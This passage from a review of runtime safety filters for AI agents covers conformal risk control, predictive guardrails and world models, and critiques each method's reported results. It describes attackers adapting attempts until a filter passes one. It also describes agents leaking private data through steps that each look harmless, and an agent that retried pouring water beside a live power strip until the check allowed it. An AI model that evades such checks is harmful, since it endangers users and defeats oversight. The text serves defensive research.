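The evidence that CORA rarely disturbs ordinary use is stronger. On 150 matching harmless tasks, it called the Diagnostician for only 0.42 percent of actions. A separate test measured task completion on 20 harmless tasks from AndroidWorld, a benchmark of everyday phone use. AutoGLM completed 6 alone and 8 with CORA, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

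CORA was much less selective on MobileRisk, a publicly available safety benchmark, where it detected 76.5 percent of unsafe cases but also flagged 53.9 percent of safe ones. AutoGLM alone detected 44.1 percent of unsafe cases and flagged 26.5 percent of safe ones, so CORA caught more hazards largely because it flagged more cases overall.

Feng and colleagues emphasize CORA's F1 score, which combines detection rate and precision. CORA scored 66.4 percent, against 19.1 percent for the general model used as a critic. However, the reported percentages fit 102 unsafe and 102 safe cases for CORA, but 7 unsafe and 123 safe for the critic. F1 scores depend heavily on the share of unsafe cases, so this comparison provides little evidence about which filter is better.

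### Harm that appears later

The harm labels are based only on the goal, the current screen and the proposed action. Feng and colleagues excluded later events so that the Guardian would not learn from information it lacks at runtime, but the guarantee therefore doesn't cover delayed harm. Suppose an agent makes a folder public and, ten steps later, saves a scan of the user's passport in it. If neither action looks harmful on its own screen, both labels are zero, and allowing both actions doesn't count as an error.

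The automated judge that labels the test data is also biased toward calling actions harmless, because its instructions for judging the agent's own mistakes make that the default when the evidence is insufficient. Labels based on outcomes, like those proposed for calibrating ReGuard, would include delayed harm, but someone would have to run the task to its end or simulate it.

### A whole run as one case

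*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) treats a complete run, from the request to the final answer, as one calibration case. The runs must be exchangeable, but the steps within a run may depend on each other in any way. A run fails if any step in it fails, so retrieving the wrong document counts as a failure even if the final answer looks right. The method combines the steps' risk scores as DreamGuard does and accepts the run if the combined score is at most a calibrated threshold. This bounds the joint probability that a run fails and is accepted.

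ToolChain-CRC also tries to allow for drift, such as a changed document collection or a less reliable tool. It gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current ones. The effective number of runs, n_eff, is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. The weighted calibration loss then has to be at most α − ε, where

ε = √(ln(m/δ) / (2·n_eff))

and m is the number of candidate thresholds. With confidence 1 − δ, the expected loss on current runs is at most

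α + L·W.

W measures the distance between the current runs and the weighted calibration runs, and L limits how much the failure rate can change per unit of distance. The theorem assumes that such a limit exists for the features that describe a run. If those features miss a new kind of failure, W can be small while the failure rate rises sharply. Opoku and Banahene estimate both numbers and present the result as a warning score instead of an exact guarantee.

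The formula also needs a lot of data. In CORA's most realistic test, the target was 8 percent and n_eff averaged 321. With 100 candidate thresholds and 95 percent confidence, ε would be 10.9 percent, which exceeds the target, so no threshold could qualify. Reducing ε to 8 percent would require an n_eff of at least 594.

That test combined a search over public text passages with a counting tool and used no language model. Partway through, Opoku and Banahene made retrieval harder and added more tool tasks. After that change, the share of runs that failed but were accepted was 35.5 percent for a filter calibrated only on final answers, 22.9 percent for a whole-run filter without the drift adjustment, and 5.5 percent for ToolChain-CRC.

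ToolChain-CRC met its target by intervening in 86.4 percent of the runs. It accepted the other 13.6 percent, and about 40 percent of those had failed. Its score was reasonably good. Retrieval failed in 91.4 percent of the runs, so at most 8.6 percent could succeed, and the filter accepted nearly all of those. But the joint budget of 8 percent also allowed it to accept many failed runs.

### Harm built from harmless steps

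Scoring each step separately and combining the scores doesn't help if every step is harmless by itself. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a private certificate, copies a field into a note and later emails the note outside the organization. The email is a leak only because the earlier steps put private data in the note.

The method keeps a ledger of harm that occurs during the run. The filter scores each proposed action and stops the run before the first one whose score exceeds the threshold. The loss is 1 if the ledger contains any harm by then. A higher threshold never stops the run earlier, and harm stays in the ledger, so the loss is monotone in the threshold. Conformal risk control then bounds the probability that a new exchangeable run causes any harm that the ledger records.

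Like DreamGuard, the filter leaves the agent undisturbed until it stops the run, so designers can calibrate the threshold by replaying recorded runs.

Yu and colleagues prove that harm can be rare per action but frequent per run. Suppose every run has 20 actions and 40 percent of runs end in a leak. In a leaking run, one action in 20, or 5 percent, is harmful, so a 5 percent limit on harm per action permits every leak. They also show that missing context can force a filter to stop harmless messages. If the filter cannot distinguish these leaks from the final messages of the harmless runs, it must stop at least 75 percent of those harmless messages to limit leaks to 10 percent of all runs.

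G-CARB therefore gives its scorer the earlier records that are linked to the proposal by a shared identifier or copied text. Yu and colleagues tested it on 984 recorded AgentDojo runs from each of two open models with 14 billion parameters, averaging over 200 random splits into calibration and test halves. The limits in the table are 5 percent, and all figures are percentages of runs:

| Measure | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-14B |
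|---|---|---|
| Harm without a filter | 13.3 | 22.5 |
| Harm with a limit on the rate per action | 13.3 | 15.4 |
| Harm with G-CARB's limit per run | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Runs stopped by G-CARB | 52 | 99 |

The limit per run worked, but with Qwen3 it left the agent almost unable to act. The links between records made little difference in this test, since a version that gave the scorer the same number of randomly chosen records did about as well. With Qwen2.5, that version completed 17 percent of tasks, compared with 44 percent without a filter.

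The links helped in a constructed test with 80 leaks and 240 similar but harmless runs. G-CARB stopped every leak and no harmless run. A filter with the full history stopped a third of the harmless runs, and one with random records stopped two-thirds. But when Yu and colleagues removed the identifiers and disguised the copied text, G-CARB missed every leak. The AgentDojo ledger also recognizes private data by exact matches, so G-CARB can miss a paraphrased secret and the guarantee may not cover it.

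### Bounds that hold at every moment

Without drift, the CORA, ToolChain-CRC and G-CARB guarantees are marginal, meaning they hold on average over possible calibration sets. A training-conditional guarantee would cover the calibration set actually drawn, but a company that recalibrates every week risks a bad threshold each time. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) limits the probability that any threshold in the sequence is too permissive.

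This requires a larger margin. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 10 percent target, the ordinary rule permits 99 calibration errors. At 90 percent confidence, a training-conditional correction that Hultberg and colleagues use for comparison permits 76, and their own anytime-valid correction permits 66. Their main theorem covers repeated recalibration, but it assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution, so it does not cover new apps or attacks.

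*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) allows the model to change during use and bounds the share of released outputs that are harmful, rather than the joint rate. For each candidate threshold, the method keeps a running number that starts at 1, rises with every harmless output the threshold would release and falls with every harmful one. If the threshold is unsafe, the number is not expected to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The system uses a threshold only after its number has reached 1/δ. When it tests several thresholds, it uses a smaller δ for each.

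This can take a long time because, with a 5 percent limit, Khosravi and Huo's update rule raises the number by at most 0.3 percent per harmless output. The number for a single threshold therefore needs more than 1,000 harmless outputs to reach 20, the level for δ = 0.05. The bound on the harmful share also includes an allowance that shrinks as the system releases more outputs, and it requires a limit on how much the risk drifts. The method is also hard to apply to phone agents because it requires a verdict on every proposal, including those it blocks, and nobody observes what a blocked tap would have done.

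### Attackers who adapt

Whatever threshold the designer chooses, calibration assumes that new cases arise in the same way as the old ones. An attacker who can see which attempts the filter blocks can break this assumption by changing them until one passes. Because the attacker selected that attempt for its low risk score, the score is no longer equally likely to hold any rank among the calibration scores. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes such a failure in groups of language models, where the adversary acts only after a clean calibration.

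An attacker who only repeats random attempts will eventually get past even a filter with a low miss rate, and one who learns from each refusal may need fewer tries. In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), a defense withstood 94 percent of a fixed set of injected instructions, but only 87 percent of instructions designed to break it.

Calibrating on attacks helps only against attackers who behave like the recorded ones. *Conf-Guard* (2026) calibrates on malicious conversations and limits the share of new ones that succeed before the filter ends them. Its guarantee requires exchangeability between conversations but not between turns, so an attacker may adapt each message to the previous answer, as long as the recorded attackers adapted in the same way. The guarantee doesn't cover a new strategy developed in response to the filter.

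A designer can also calibrate against the worst case in a fixed set of changes to the input. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that conformal risk control still works if each calibration loss is the largest that any change in the set can cause. For images, the set could contain every alteration below a certain size. A phone screen has no comparable set, because an attacker can write any message on it.

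## How well language models foresee the effects of software actions

A safety envelope for a software agent depends on a model that predicts what a click or a command will do. ReGuard learned its safety values in a simulator, and CORA scores the current screen without predicting the next one. Without a simulator, a language model could make the predictions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a language world model as a text generator that uses the interaction so far and the agent's next action to predict what the agent will observe. It covers seven kinds of software environment, including terminals, websites, phones and tool calls. Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Using World Model*, trained a world model for Microsoft Office that describes in words how the screen will change and then draws the new screen, so that an agent can compare actions before taking one. A model used in a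 safety envelope must also foresee the rare action that does harm.

### SafePred

*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a computer's system-wide Python version to get a Python project running. The project runs, but other programs that need the old version break. A guardrail that judges only the current step would probably allow the change.

SafePred uses a language model to predict the consequences first. The model reads the task, a text version of the screen, the last seven steps, the agent's plan and a list of safety policies. It describes the immediate change on the screen and the likely effect on the rest of the task, and names any policy the action would violate. A rule turns the violations into a risk score. If the score exceeds a fixed threshold, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action. Chen and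 colleagues consider chains of step-by-step predictions unreliable, so SafePred does not simulate the steps in between. *JANUS* (2026) similarly has a model write a summary of the expected future and then judge it.

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the predictor. They used 100 desktop tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark, covering prompt injection and the agent's own misbehavior, and 84 web tasks from WASP with malicious instructions on the page. The figures are percentages of tasks:

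| Guardrail | OS-Harm, policies followed | OS-Harm, task completed | WASP, policies followed | WASP, task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 22.0 | 54.8 | 63.1 |
| HarmonyGuard (current step only) | 93.0 | 24.0 | 92.9 | 76.2 |
| SafePred | 99.0 | 35.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

Most of this gain concerns immediate risks. Only 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks involve delayed harm, such as insecure code. The agent followed the policies in 41 of them without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred, so only three tasks provide direct evidence of long-term foresight. The paper also gives a completion rate of 35 percent for these tasks, which is impossible with 44 tasks. Its other figures imply that the agent completed 11 with SafePred, compared with 10 without a guardrail.

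When weaker models made the predictions, the agent followed the policies in 92 to 94 percent of OS-Harm tasks but completed only 19 to 24 percent. Chen and colleagues explain that models without special training often mistook reasonable exploration for a serious risk. They acknowledge that a predictive guardrail depends on accurate and calibrated predictions. SafePred's threshold was not calibrated on held-out data, so there is no bound on how often it misses risks or raises false alarms.

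### Advice and enforcement

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined where such gains come from. They ran four agents in two environments. In one setup, the agent acted without predictions. With advice, it could ask a world model about a proposed action but was free to ignore the answer. With enforcement, a check modeled on SafePred blocked risky actions and made the agent revise them. The same language model served as both agent and predictor.

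HarnessAudit, the first environment, contains office-like digital workflows with limits on tools, data and information flow. Its safety score starts at 100 and loses points for breaches, so a score of 85 does not mean that 85 percent of runs were safe. Completion is also a score out of 100, with partial credit:

| Agent | Safety: none | Safety: advice | Safety: enforced | Completion: none | Completion: advice | Completion: enforced |
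|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Enforcement raised the safety score of all four agents but lowered completion for three. Advice lowered the safety score of two. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, since the Qwen agent scored 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 in three separate baselines without prediction. Its drop with advice looks real, because its score also fell, by 5.9 and 4.8 points, when two other models made the predictions. With those predictors, enforcement raised its score by 2.7 and 3.7 points instead of 8.3.

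Results on IS-Bench, a simulation of household tasks, were mixed. Under enforcement, the share of runs in which Gemini finished the task and passed every safety check rose from 20.4 to 33.0 percent. The share hardly changed for Qwen and GPT-5.6-Terra, and it fell from 28.3 to 21.2 percent for GLM. Task success fell by about 4 points for every agent except Qwen, which stayed the same. These figures are noisy too. GPT-5.6-Terra's share of safe successes was 5.5 points lower when advice was available, even though it never asked for any.

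Enforcement also used 6.3 times as many tokens per task as no prediction did in the digital workflows and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks.

### High accuracy, missed harm

Zhao and colleagues then tested seven models as predictors on recorded runs. Each model read the history and a proposed action, and judged whether that action or a specific later one would break a safety rule. The predictions extended up to six actions ahead in digital workflows and three in household tasks.

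They measured accuracy (the share of all judgments that were right), precision (the share of warnings that were right) and recall (the share of risky actions that the model flagged). Several models' accuracy stayed fairly steady as the horizon grew, but their recall dropped sharply after the first action. Recall fell comparatively little for Qwen-AgentWorld, the model trained for this kind of prediction.

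A model can have high accuracy and still miss harmful actions, because most actions are harmless. If 20 of 1,000 actions are harmful, a model that never warns has an accuracy of 98 percent and a recall of zero. A model that catches 15 of the 20 and raises 49 false alarms has a recall of 75 percent, but its accuracy is only 94.6 percent. Its precision is 23 percent, so about three in four of its warnings are false.

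Predicting the intermediate steps one by one had no consistent advantage over judging the later action directly. When Qwen3.5-27B had the full safety rules and looked six actions ahead in a digital workflow, the step-by-step method had higher accuracy but lower recall. Its errors can build up, as in the chained predictions of robot models.

The longer forecasts are also harder than an envelope requires, because they involve predicting which action the agent will choose later, while the safety value depends on what the agent could still do. Poor recall six actions ahead therefore does not rule out an envelope, but poor recall for the next action would immediately let harmful actions through the filter.

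### Does the agent use the forecast?

In the digital workflows, agents asked for advice in 25 to 47 percent of runs. They changed their next action after about 90 percent of consultations, but the recorded rate at which unsafe actions became safe was at most 20 percent. In three runs that Zhao and colleagues traced, the agent treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and carried out the action it had already prepared.

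To test whether the content of a forecast matters, they altered the feedback in the enforced setting. These are the scores for Qwen3.5-27B in the digital workflows:

| Feedback | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction or check | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text instead of explanation and advice | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Prediction inverted | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Action tried out in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

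Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents do not use predictions faithfully, since safety improved even with irrelevant text. But the altered feedback kept the model's original judgment of whether the action was risky. It also left out the numerical risk score, the policies and the suggested actions, so the test supports only the narrower conclusion that Qwen's safety gain didn't depend on the missing details. Those details probably did help the agent find an acceptable way to finish the task. For Gemini, the same change lowered both scores.

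Inverting the prediction also reversed the risk judgment. The agent then did almost nothing, so it completed little of its work but also broke few rules, which raised its safety score. Gemini reached a perfect safety score this way, with a completion score of 4.7.

The sandbox replaced the forecast with the observed result of running the action in a separate copy of the environment. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 with normal predictions to 82.4, which suggests that prediction errors had lowered its score. Qwen and GLM did not improve. They may have considered the evidence and still committed violations, because a correct next state does not show whether the agent can still avoid failure from there. For example, a car 8 m from a wall has not hit anything yet, but it may be moving too fast to stop.

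The revision loop adds a risk because each revision gives a harmful action another chance to pass the check. In one household run, the check blocked an agent from pouring water beside a live power strip and returned an instruction to switch the strip off. The simulator didn't allow that, so the agent proposed pouring again. The predictor then estimated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, and the agent poured the water.

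### Identical screens with different outcomes

Some prediction errors occur because the input doesn't show everything that determines an action's effect. A phone may show the same screen whether someone has copied a password or a web address, but "paste" will insert different text. In *The GUI Is Not the State*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 800 pairs of such situations from real Android apps. In each pair, the screen and the next action are identical, but a hidden difference in the files, clipboard, list order or timers leads to different outcomes.

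Three world models that received only their usual input predicted both outcomes correctly in none of the pairs, because a deterministic model always gives the same answer to identical inputs. Adding the raw history raised the share of pairs predicted correctly to between 5 and 16 percent. Using a small model trained to reconstruct the hidden state from the history raised it to between 60 and 77 percent, and supplying the true state raised it to between 70 and 89 percent.

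Even with the true state, the models got 7 to 19 percent of individual outcomes wrong. Liu and colleagues chose these cases because they depend on hidden information, so the error rates do not describe ordinary phone use. Still, the results show that a history of actions is not yet a reliable substitute for access to the software's state.

### Scores that rank errors

As in the maze, a calibrated filter with an uninformative score keeps its guarantee by rejecting nearly everything. A common measure of a score's quality is the AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a random bad case as riskier than a random good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. If the scores of safe and harmful actions follow normal curves of equal width, a filter calibrated on harmful actions has to reject these shares of safe actions:

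| AUROC | Rejected at a 10% miss rate | Rejected at a 1% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 90% | 99% |
| 0.70 | 71% | 94% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 17% |

Current confidence scores for language agents are mostly near the top of this table. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, asked agents at every step how likely they were to succeed. They compared this answer with the product of the agent's confidence in its individual steps, and with a baseline that knows only how many steps have passed. HotpotQA consists of questions that require several searches, and ALFWorld of simulated household tasks. The AUROC values were:

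| Agent and task | Stated chance of success | Product of step confidences | Step count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.293 | 0.662 | 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, counting steps worked best because failing runs tend to continue to the 50-step limit. The Llama agent's stated confidence was worse than chance because it tended to be higher in runs that failed. Recalibrating that confidence brought its average calibration error below 0.001 but left an AUROC of 0.498, because the corrected score was nearly the same in every case. In all four configurations tested, including one with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, agents were overconfident late in a run.

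*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared more kinds of score for five models on four sets of tool-use tasks. Scores based on the agent's token probabilities were unreliable, with an AUROC below 0.5 in 91 of 240 results. Asking the model to assess its completed run gave an average AUROC of 0.69, and comparing the types of action across repeated runs gave 0.71. Both averages use the best variant for each model and task set, chosen after seeing the results, so a designer choosing in advance should expect a lower AUROC.

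Comparing repeated runs also requires three more runs of the same task, which is impractical if each run sends a payment. Both studies measured task failure rather than harm, and a score might be better or worse at ranking harmful actions than at ranking failed tasks. A designer would have to measure the difference on labeled hazards from the software in question.

Many language models also give coarse risk scores. If more than 10 percent of recorded hazards score exactly zero, a filter can keep misses under 10 percent only by also rejecting actions that score zero, which means rejecting every action.

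### Widening a prediction made of words

With a conformal tube, a designer can widen a predicted position by 0.4 m and check whether the result touches a wall. Text predictions have no comparable unit of distance. A report that an agent sent Ann $100 has almost the same characters as a report that it sent her $1,000, while a paraphrase of the first report may share few words with it.

Scoring by meaning solves part of this problem. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains models to predict the meaning of the next state instead of its exact wording. In a household game, its model leaves out the numbers that identify objects, but in a payment app such a number could identify the recipient. Bouchard and Chauhan used a language model to judge whether two runs had the same outcome. They checked 1,365 of its judgments against the database and found 12 percent of the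 pairs it called equivalent were not. If a designer used this judge to score predictions, the conformal guarantee would cover the judge's verdicts even when they were wrong.

Another option is to describe the state in named fields, such as a file's location or the clipboard's contents, and count how many the model gets wrong. The best state estimator tested by Liu and colleagues was exactly right in 88.6 percent of cases on average, so 90 percent coverage on similar cases would require a threshold that allows at least one wrong field. That field could be an email's recipient, so the filter would have to reject every email that would be harmful if sent to the wrong person. A threshold of zero would leave no margin for error in the prediction.

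When the failure set involves an amount, the designer can score only the error in the safety margin instead of comparing whole states. For an agent that must not overdraw an account, the score is the predicted balance minus the actual balance, so only optimistic errors count against the model. If 99 recorded payments give a threshold of $25 at α = 0.1, the filter passes a payment only when the predicted balance is at least $25. This margin has the same form as the one for the braking car, and it also requires new cases to resemble the old ones.

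A data leak either happens or doesn't, so it has no such margin. If 2 percent of actions leak data, a model that always predicts "no leak" is right 98 percent of the time and meets a 90 percent coverage target without any margin. Only calibration on recorded leaks would reveal that it misses every leak, and that again requires a score that ranks leaks above harmless actions. DreamGuard takes its scores from a predicted latent instead of text, but calibrates them only on safe runs.

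A world model could also list several possible outcomes with their probabilities. The nonconformity score is then 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true outcome, and the filter rejects an action if any harmful outcome scores within the threshold. For the paste command, the list could include both the web address and the password, so the filter could respond to the uncertainty without measuring a distance between them. But if the true outcome is missing from the list in 8 percent of cases, no finite threshold can give more than 92 percent coverage.

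The most explicit alternative is a world model written as a program. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes a system in which a language model turned the rules of games and recorded play into Python code. A planner searched that code for legal moves and matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of ten games. A program has named variables, and engineers can run it beside the real software to find where their results differ. But those games came with written rules, while a company's software may depend on permissions, other users and outside services that neither its documentation nor its logs fully describe.
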